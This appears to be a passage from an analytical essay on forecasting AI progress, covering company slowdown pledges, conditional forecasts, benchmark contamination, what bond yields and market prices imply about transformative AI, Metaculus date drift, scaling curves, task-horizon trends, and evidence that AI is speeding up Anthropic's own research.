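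Anthropic's forecast alone had not been enough to make it slow down. The company had expected powerful AI by early 2027 since at least March 2025, yet Amodei says he became convinced of the need for pacing only in the months before his essay. He also argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. This may explain part of the delay, but the incident and the recent acceleration evidently mattered too.

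His warning may also be impossible to score. If companies slow down and no such attack has happened by September 2027, Amodei could credit the slowdown and his critics could say the danger was never real. Researchers could learn more by testing whether new agents can carry out such an attack in a closed simulation.

### What has happened since

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman replied that he agreed with Amodei. OpenAI joined Anthropic in promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but Mowshowitz says neither company has given evaluators the full access that an employee has.

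Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back. Trump also expected AI to be enormously powerful, but saw this as a reason to go faster.

Rivalry also limits what companies will do alone. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says Altman told employees in October that OpenAI could not give up its competitive edge while waiting for others to agree. The leading companies were planning a joint standards body but disagreed about whether it should test models itself.

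The clearest case of restraint based on a forecast came on 30 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and that its CEO, Dario Amodei, said the delay was not a response to any incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. He describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

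Even in this case, the forecast may not be the only cause. In September Amodei had urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. A company about to sell shares may also want to look responsible. Karpf objects that Amodei proposed to regulate the pace of a race that his own company was winning.

The effect of the delay will be hard to measure. If the task horizon doubles every four to seven months, six weeks of lost progress would make it 13 to 21% shorter than without the delay, which is well within the margin of error for a single system. Companies can also move their computers to other work. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for that class of models fell by 59%. Other models received 17% more, which made up for about 85% of the fall. By these figures,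 the total fell by only about 2%.

Others want firmer limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

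### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The AI Futures Project assumes that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so it does not have to predict laws, company decisions or the effect of its own warnings. *AI 2027* would help make its own dates wrong if it persuaded governments to slow AI down.

Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 50% chance by 2030 without a deliberate slowdown and a 20% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 40%, the overall probability is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%. If the forecast frightens governments enough to raise the chance of a slowdown to 70%, the overall probability drops to 29%. The two conditional forecasts are still correct, just as the hospital forecasts with and without restrictions were.

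But a government preparing for 2030 needs the overall probability, and a reader who overlooks the condition will think it is 50%. The forecast also becomes hard to score once anyone slows down, because someone has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic's six-week delay already means that AI is advancing slightly slower than it could. Forecasters whose dates were too early can then blame the slowdown. Stating a threshold would help, such as counting only slowdowns that delay all the leading companies by at least six months.

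The condition rules out deliberately slowing AI development, but not speeding it up. A forecast may still help to make itself true if it attracts investment that pays for more computers, which makes faster progress feasible.

Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts so that policymakers can see how their decisions would affect AI. An ordinary conditional forecast can mislead them about this, because governments are more likely to act when AI is advancing quickly. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast or a slow path:

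| | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments slow AI down | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of the milestone without a slowdown | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of the milestone with a slowdown | 60% | 10% |

A slowdown makes the milestone less likely on either path. But most slowdowns happen on the fast path, so the chance of the milestone is 50% in the cases where governments slow AI down and only 32% in the cases where they don't. A policymaker who compared these two figures would wrongly conclude that a slowdown makes the milestone more likely. The useful comparison is between imposing a slowdown whichever path AI is on, which gives a 35% chance of the milestone, and imposing none, which gives a 50% chance.

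### Benchmarks as targets

Companies can also make a forecast of a test score come true without improving AI's general ability by the same amount. Sarma and colleagues treat this as a form of Goodhart's law and take their wording of the law from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. They cite sources for most of their examples.

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the level of human experts. GPT-4 was certainly the better system, but it may also have seen some of the questions during training. When researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 supplied it 57% of the time. Some options are easy to guess from the others, so this result raises suspicion but doesn't prove that the score was inflated.

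Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LM Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. This version differed substantially from the one Meta released. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a math benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned this only when OpenAI announced a new model's score. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on this material. Access alone doesn't show that OpenAI broke the agreement, but it makes the scores harder to trust.

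Testing a system on new questions of the same kind can show how much of an improvement is real. Suppose a company's score on a public test rises from 50% to 80%, while its score on equally difficult unpublished questions rises from 50% to 65%. About half of the gain is specific to the public test. A forecaster who predicted 80% would be right about the public score but would overestimate what the system can do elsewhere. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month and tests that companies never see.

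Measures of how much AI research is automated could become targets too. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider their plans if AI automates more than half of AI research. Companies that want to impress investors now have a reason to report a high figure, but they would have a reason to report a low one if crossing 50% led to restrictions. Outside evaluators could check the figure only if they could see the companies' internal records and decide for themselves what counts as automated.

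## What market prices and revised forecasts say about AI

Investors lose money when their forecasts are wrong, so market prices may be a better guide to what people really expect from AI than company announcements are. If markets are efficient, prices already reflect what investors know about AI progress, but almost all prices also depend on other things.

### Why growth or extinction should raise interest rates

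In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued for watching the long-term real interest rate, which is what lenders earn above inflation. It should rise if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. People save less if they expect to be dead, or if they expect to be much richer later and so need the money less. Borrowers then have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

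Suppose someone can spend a dollar now or lend it for a year. A dollar next year is worth less to them because they are impatient, because they may not live to spend it, and because they will probably be richer. The interest has to make up for all of this, which for small numbers gives roughly

r = ρ + x + θg

Here r is the yearly real interest rate, ρ is impatience, x is the yearly risk of extinction and g is the growth of people's spending. The number θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If θ is 1, someone who becomes 2% richer values an extra dollar about 2% less.

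With θ at 1, impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone is certain of 30% growth, which Chow and colleagues assume would follow transformative AI, the rate is 31%. With 2% growth and a 5% risk of extinction, it is 8%.

Uncertainty about growth weakens the effect. With a 10% chance of 30% growth and a 90% chance of 2% growth, average growth is 4.8% and the formula gives a rate of 5.8%. The correct rate is about 5.3%, because lenders value the money more if the boom doesn't come, which gives the 2% case more weight.

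To estimate 30-year real interest rates, Chow and colleagues assumed that transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. In their model, its arrival brings a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of 30% growth from then on. Without transformative AI, the model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8%.

| Chance of transformative AI, as seen from the end of 2022 | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
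|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The rate depends little on which outcome investors expect. In the 45% case, it is 5.8% if AI never causes extinction and 6.3% if it always does.

The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, and real rates in Chow and colleagues' data had never exceeded 5%. They concluded that investors thought transformative AI very unlikely within ten years. If investors were wrong, anyone who realized it could profit by betting that rates would rise.

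### Evidence for the link

Data from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia give the argument some support. When the real rate on inflation-linked government bonds was higher, growth over the next 10 to 20 years also tended to be higher. But the British data begin only in 1985 and the American data in 1999, so they contain few separate 20-year periods. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), adds inflation forecasts from 89 countries and finds a similar link. Some earlier studies found a weak or negative link, often because they used short-term rates or rougher estimates of expected inflation. None of these data include growth near 30%.

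The evidence on extinction is indirect. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Someone who expects only their own early death can still save for their children, so expecting everyone to die should discourage saving at least as much.

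### Where rates stand now

Real rates have risen a good deal since Chow and colleagues wrote. *US-Anleihen* (2026) gives American real rates on 23 November 2026 as 2.58% for five years, 2.78% for ten and 3.19% for thirty. At an auction four days earlier, ten-year inflation-linked bonds paid 2.903%, the most since 2002. A year before, they paid 1.843%, according to Tipswatch's *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand* (2025).

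If AI explained the whole 1.6-point rise in the 30-year rate since 2022, the table would imply roughly a 25% chance of transformative AI within about 20 years. But there are plenty of other explanations. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) points to high inflation and an expected Federal Reserve rate increase. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that rates jumped after the 2025 tariffs and the start of the US-Iran war. Econbrowser's *Whither Real Rates?* cites government borrowing and a loss of confidence in economic policy. The ten-year rate was also higher in January 2000, at 4.41%, when few investors can have been thinking about transformative AI.

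Nobody knows what the interest rate would be without AI. The model's estimate of it was 1.2 percentage points above the actual rate in 2022, an error larger than the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. So we can't use interest rates to tell a 10% chance from a 20% chance. They are much better evidence against a widespread belief that transformative AI will probably arrive within ten years, because that belief should raise rates by more than six points.

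The rates for different periods support this. If ten-year bonds pay 2.78% and thirty-year bonds pay 3.19%, the average rate for years 11 to 30 is roughly (30 × 3.19 − 10 × 2.78)/20, or 3.4%. On Chow and colleagues' assumptions, that rate should be far higher if investors were confident of an AI boom before 2056. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations didn't show up in interest rates.

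### How bonds react to new AI models

Changes in interest rates can be studied without knowing the rates' normal level. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines American government bonds around major AI releases. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a model. Yields, the yearly returns buyers can expect from the bonds, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outsiders had tried some of the models early.

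Yields often move this much for other reasons. *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the ten-year real yield rose 0.29 points in ten days that November. *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (Enna, 2026) reports that 30-year yields briefly fell by about 0.09 points in August because the government announced it would buy back more long-term bonds.

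Andrews and Farboodi therefore repeated their calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. For the 15 trading days on either side of a release, random dates produced a result as extreme as the real one about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. For 30 days on either side, this happened 13% of the time, so the evidence for a lasting fall is weaker.

The evidence is stronger for releases that seemed to bring general AI closer. Metaculus's median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17. In the shorter window, they fell at least as much around random dates less than 1% of the time. Yields didn't rise around the other 13, possibly because those releases weren't bad news. On a separate Metaculus question, the average forecast chance of human-level AI before 2040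 also rose slightly around those 13.

The fall is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument implies. Taken literally, the standard model suggests that each release lowered either expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), favoured explanations of this kind. Across 30 releases, these reductions add up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Growth in the United States averages only about 2% a year, so it would be strange if signs of faster AI progress had removed most of the growth investors expected.

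Another explanation is that investors expect AI to benefit only some people. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. AI enriches people who own shares and other risky assets, but the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to lose income and so save more, which lowers the safe rate. Chow and colleagues had argued that inequality would matter less, because the rich have the most influence on asset prices and would want to save less. If Maresca is right, low rates are weak evidence against an AI boom, though they could still be evidence against expected extinction.

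Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) offer a third explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Faster growth would raise tax revenue, which would make government debt safer and lower its yield. If so, insurance against an American government default should also get cheaper around releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in its price. Their results are good evidence that bond investors react to AI news, but not that they expect slower growth.

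### What happened to Nvidia after DeepSeek

Share prices are even harder to interpret. On 27 January 2025 the chip maker Nvidia lost 17% of its value, almost $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors were reacting to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $5.6 million on computing for the final training of R1's base model. Nvidia might sell fewer chips if AI companies could manage with fewer.

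Nvidia's share price had clearly not reflected this news, although much of it was already public. DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier and published the cost figure in December. Investors may have been slow to understand this information, or they may have been reacting to the sudden rise in the number of people using DeepSeek's app. Nvidia's shares regained about 9% the next day, so the first reaction may also have been too strong.

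Shares in Nvidia, the best-known AI stock, fell because of a cheaper way to build good AI. The cheaper method was progress, so anyone who used Nvidia's share price to measure AI progress would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Neither Nvidia nor the American stock market as a whole reacted clearly around the 30 releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied.

Ownership may also matter for bonds. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fall when companies release models whose weights they keep private, but rise when they release models anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's. This fits explanations in which interest rates depend on who gains from AI.

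Even the whole stock market is a poor measure of expected growth, because growth also raises interest rates, and with them the return investors require from shares. Suppose shares pay $5 a year, investors require a return of 7%, and payments grow by 2% a year. The shares are worth 5/(0.07 − 0.02), or $100. If AI raises both growth and the required return by three percentage points, they are worth 5/(0.10 − 0.05), which is still $100. If the required return rises by more than growth does, share prices fall even though the economy is expected to grow faster.

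### Why investors may not correct the price

Chow and colleagues estimated that if real rates were three percentage points too low, investors could make about $1 trillion from long-term American government bonds alone. They thought professional investors were unlikely to overlook so much money.

But investors can run out of money before the price corrects, as Shleifer and Vishny described, and this risk is especially serious here because they might have to wait years to collect. A fund that holds 20-year inflation-linked bonds loses about 20% of its value when real rates rise by one point, and gains about as much when they fall by one. An investor who borrowed to bet three times their own money on rising rates would lose about 60% of that money if rates fell by a point before the AI boom arrived.

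An investor who bet against long-term bonds at the end of 2022 would have made roughly 30% by November 2026, before costs. Inflation and government borrowing could have produced the same profit, so it doesn't prove that the investor was right about AI.

The winnings may also be worthless, because AI could kill everyone soon after investors recognise the danger, leaving no time to spend the money, or make everything so plentiful that nobody needs it. Chow and colleagues reply that people who expect this should borrow now and spend the money at once. If you think there is a 50% chance of extinction next year, you expect to repay only half of what you borrow. But few people can borrow for 30 years at the government's rate, and pension fund managers who fear extinction can't spend their members' savings early. Prices could therefore stay wrong even if many investors expected transformative AI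 soon.

The formula may also fail in an AI boom. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. If growth mostly meant more of today's goods, a richer person would have little use for another dollar. But if AI led to a treatment that added ten healthy years to people's lives, they might save as much as possible to afford it. Andrews and Farboodi say the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper acknowledges such models, in which faster growth need not raise real rates.

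### Why median dates drift later

Forecasting platforms avoid many of these problems by asking directly when AI will reach a given level. In August 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of "weakly general AI" was April 2027. By July 2026, it had moved to August 2028. Even a perfect forecaster's median date moves later as long as the event hasn't happened, so this shift doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters lost confidence.

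Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening each year. The total chance reaches 50% after about 3.1 years, so the median date is about 3.1 years away. If a year passes without the event, the median date is still about 3.1 years away, so it has moved a year later.

Under the martingale rule, nobody can foresee which way a good forecast will be revised on average. A forecast that falls while an event hasn't happened is consistent with this rule, because it would have risen to 100% if the event had happened. For example, if the chance that an event happens within five years starts at 67%, there might be a 20% chance that it happens in the first year, which raises the forecast to 100%, and an 80% chance that it doesn't, which lowers the forecast to 59%. The average is still 67%. Anyone who looks only at questions that are still open sees only the falls.

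The speed of the drift depends on what the forecaster believes.

| Forecaster's belief | Median at the start | Median after a year without the event | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely at any time in the next four years | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| 20% chance every year | 37 months | 49 months | 12 months |
| Even odds that the yearly chance is 50% or 10% | 27 months | 50 months | 23 months |

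All the medians are counted from the start. The last forecaster doesn't know whether the problem is easy or hard, so a year without success is evidence that it is hard.

If forecasters had assumed the same chance of success every year, 11 months without success would have moved the Metaculus median 11 months later, from April 2027 to March 2028. It moved 16 months, so only five months of the shift need another explanation. Those five months correspond to a drop in the forecasters' yearly chance from about 34% to about 28%. That drop could be a reasonable response to 11 months without success if they had been unsure how hard the problem was. But if they had expected the chance to grow each year as AI improved, the median should have moved less than 11 months, and they must have changed their minds by more than the five-month difference suggests.

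Forecasters may also have changed their minds about the tests rather than about AI. To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a kind of Turing test and explore the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, among other tasks. If companies have little interest in running these tests, the forecast date can move later even while AI improves quickly.

When forecasters assume a constant yearly chance of an event, their predicted date moves a year later each year. A shift to an earlier date is therefore stronger evidence that they changed their minds than a shift to a later one. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts on questions like Metaculus's went from about 50 years away to about five. The date in surveys of AI researchers also moved earlier, from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in 2024, whereas a constant yearly chance would have moved it eight years later.

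It is harder to tell whether forecasters revised their forecasts efficiently. Andrews and Farboodi report that the Metaculus forecast for human-level AI before 2040 rose steeply and almost without interruption between January and June 2022. Nordhaus found similar runs of revisions among economic forecasters, who absorbed news too slowly. But several impressive AI systems appeared in those months, so each rise may have been a prompt response to something new. To find out, researchers would need many questions with fixed deadlines, including some where the event has already happened.

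## Whether the trends in AI progress will hold

Most forecasts of AI extend a trend, so their accuracy depends on whether it continues. Some measures of AI have improved at a steady rate for years, while others have jumped or changed speed. In 2026, researchers began to argue about how much AI was speeding up its own development.

### Training loss and computing power

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its training loss measures how poorly it does this. If a model gives the correct next piece a 10% chance every time, its loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along smooth curves as developers use more data, larger models and more computing power. Some of these curves held over more than a ten-million-fold range. They roughly follow the formula

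loss = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the computing power used in training, and researchers fit A and α to the data. E is the irreducible error, which remains because nobody can always guess how a sentence continues. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated in 2022 that E was about 1.7. By their estimates, the rest of the loss shrinks by about 30% with each tenfold increase in computing power, so a loss of 2.3 would fall to 2.1 with ten times the computing power and to 2.0 with a hundred times.

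OpenAI used such a curve to predict the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power, and reported that the prediction was accurate. This is a far better record than economists have in forecasting growth, although a company can choose which of its successes to publish. The curve also assumes a fixed training method, and it can't predict how much computing power companies will buy. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published data in November 2026 on how its models had improved over time in perplexity, a measure closely related to loss. It asked other companies to do the same and proposed using the measure to monitor the pace of AI development.

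### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A model's loss is a poor guide to what it can do, and most tests of ability soon become too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by combining many tests. It used nearly 40 when Epoch AI published *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* and now uses more than 50. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, from the models' scores. Two models can be compared even if they were never given the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they were given. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

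Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the best score on Epoch's index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. At the later rate, the best model in November 2026, 15 months after GPT-5, should have scored about 169. According to the website Globaia, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the trend, but scores can shift by a few points when Epoch recalculates the index.

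Epoch AI warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are rough, so the earlier pace is less certain. Equal gains on the index may also not be equally useful. A forecaster can extend the trend in the index with some confidence and still not know what a model that scores 190 will be able to do.

### Sudden jumps in ability

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks, including some arithmetic, on which models did little better than guessing until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each digit is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

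| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement in a model's accuracy on each digit looks like a sudden leap when only whole answers are scored. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods. A forecaster who measures accuracy per digit in small models might predict such a jump. But the forecast has to be precise, since predicting 95% accuracy per digit instead of 90% nearly doubles the predicted score on whole answers. The jump also matters to users, because a single wrong digit makes an invoice wrong.

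The way tests are scored doesn't explain every jump in model performance. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models did no better than chance on some tests until their training loss fell below a certain level, even with a smooth metric.

Luck in training may also cause sudden jumps in ability. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting values. On some tasks, the copies tended either to learn a general method or to fail, with few results in between. Suppose 10% of copies succeed at one size, 50% at the next and 90% at the one after. The average rises steadily, but a company that trains only one model of each size sees a jump at a size determined by chance. Companies can't afford to repeat their largest training runs dozens of times, so even if they can predict the probability of a new ability, they may not know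 which model will have it.

A trend in one ability may also not help predict progress in another. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that someone in 2013 could have extended the trend in speech recognition to 2015, but had no way to anticipate the rapid gains in reading comprehension after 2016. Individual discoveries are even harder to predict from a trend. According to thezvi, Claude and Levent Alpoge have now proved the Riemann hypothesis, the last of the three problems in Hilbert's lecture to remain open.

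### Where the trend line starts

The task horizon, the length of task that a system completes in half of its attempts, appears to grow exponentially, so a forecast depends heavily on the estimated doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Globaia gives 129 days since 2023. The table applies each rate to the 320-minute horizon that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

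| Start of trend line | Doubling time | Task horizon after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 129 days | 38 hours | 270 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours | 1,570 hours |

After two years, the forecasts range from less than two weeks of full-time work to about nine months. A long record is more reliable unless the rate of growth has changed, but a few unusual models can distort a short one. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first hint of faster growth in 2024 rested on only six data points. Later models supported it, but anyone who tries many starting dates and keeps the steepest line will usually overestimate future growth.

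By April 2026 the longest measured horizon was about 17 hours, for Anthropic's Mythos. Projecting forward from Opus 4.5 gives 15 hours for that date at the 89-day rate and less than 9 at the 196-day rate, so the measurement supports the faster rate. But METR considers its figures above 16 hours unreliable. Both rates predict a horizon above 16 hours by November 2026, so METR's tasks can no longer show which rate is right.

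The tests stop working because they contain too few long tasks. Suppose a system's odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long, and METR has ten tasks of eight hours each. If the system completes eight of them, its odds are 4 to 1, and its horizon, the task length at which its odds are even, is 4 × 8, or 32 hours. With seven successes the horizon would be 19 hours, and with nine it would be 72. The result of a single task can therefore account for most of the difference between the forecasts.

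Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted Mythos's gain on the capabilities index into a horizon of 87 hours, about five times METR's figure. The gap shows how little such conversions can settle. METR has also introduced an "expenditure horizon", based on when an AI agent becomes more expensive than a person. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* says this measure reveals a lot about what AI can do alone but very little about how much AI speeds up researchers.

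Records of real work suggest slower growth than benchmarks do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's internal figures on the length of research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, this length grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade, while real work is messy. That is a good reason to distrust a forecast that AI will complete 92-hour tasks in ordinary jobs. But four months is a short period, and staff may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some progress.

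### Whether reasoning models were a structural break

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which learn through trial and error to work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures clearly accelerated, and separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best.

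Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that the improvement in AI had come largely without larger training runs.

The dates fit less well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration of Epoch's index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and the change in METR's task horizon to October 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* uses similar data but dates the METR change to February or March, and notes that several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster trend.

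Part of the mismatch may come from fitting two lines that have to meet. Suppose progress runs at 6 points a year until September 2024, then jumps by 4 points and continues at 14 a year. The second line is steeper by 8 points a year, so it needs an extra half a year to make up the 4-point jump. The estimated break is then March 2024, although nothing changed until September. The method doesn't explain why ordinary models were also improving faster. The comparison with 6 points a year is also somewhat unfair, because companies put most of their effort into reasoning models once they had them.

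Reasoning models probably caused a structural break, but other improvements had already begun to speed up progress. Forecasters outside OpenAI could hardly have predicted when the break would come. The idea of having a model write out its steps had been public since 2022, but OpenAI had not published how well training models on such steps worked.

Some of the faster growth may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once trial-and-error training takes up a large share of companies' computing power. If total computing power grows fivefold a year and the share used for this training rises from 1% to 50% over two years, the computing power used for it grows about 35-fold a year. After that, it can't grow much faster than the total.

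### Whether AI research by AI is causing another break

From August to October 2026, Tom Cunningham, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR examined internal data at Anthropic to see whether AI was accelerating the company's research. They published their report on 5 November. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they write that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

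The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. According to Globaia, the company's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The technical report, or system card, for Haiku 5.5 had put the ratio at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October.

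The choice of models strongly affects the result. Thezvi concedes that with only the released models, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Adding other companies' models lowers the acceleration from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic was behind in 2025 and has since caught up, which would make 1.4 closer to the truth, or because other companies tuned their earlier models to these benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low. Epoch AI's public index rose by 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, or about 19 a year. That is roughly 1.3 times the earlier trend and supports the lower figure for the industry as a whole.

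METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the causes multiply one another, AI alone makes progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast, and everything else adds about 15%. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

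The timing is a problem for the claim that AI started the acceleration. The faster trend begins in October 2025, but by Anthropic's own ratings, its models led only 1% of its research work in March 2026 and 26% in August. AI could have helped researchers before it led the work, but METR thinks other causes were important in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. But a breakthrough might explain it, since progress was faster for two years after reasoning models appeared.

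Records of programming work also suggest that AI is helping. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years with little change. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that coding agents must still have at least doubled each researcher's output. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

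Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk assessment, because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. When individuals work faster, the company also doesn't speed up by the same amount, because experiments still have to wait for computers.

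### A one-off gain or a feedback loop

The disagreement matters because the gain could lead to further gains, through the recursive self-improvement that Amodei warned about. Suppose AI now advances at twice its old pace, and that pace changes by a fixed percentage each time AI makes as much progress as used to take a year.

| Change in pace per old year of progress | Old years of progress in the next 12 months |
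|---|---|
| −20% | 1.7 |
| None | 2.0 |
| +20% | 2.5 |
| +50% | 4.1 |

AI progress could slow if discoveries become harder to make or companies run short of computers for experiments. METR saw no clear sign of such a bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the investigation. thezvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small differences in acceleration can greatly change when things happen.

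According to Globaia, the AI Futures Project's model predicts that if a feedback loop has started, AI will make as much progress in 2027 as it would have made in four to five years at the old pace. Three months earlier, even the most bullish member of the group had put the chance of the current pace at less than 4%. After METR's report, all six of the group's forecasters expected an AI better than the best human researchers in 2027. Writers at the publication *Scheme* reply that a one-time jump fits METR's data equally well. If the jump came from one larger training run and progress has really sped up by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, they expect superintelligence around 2030.

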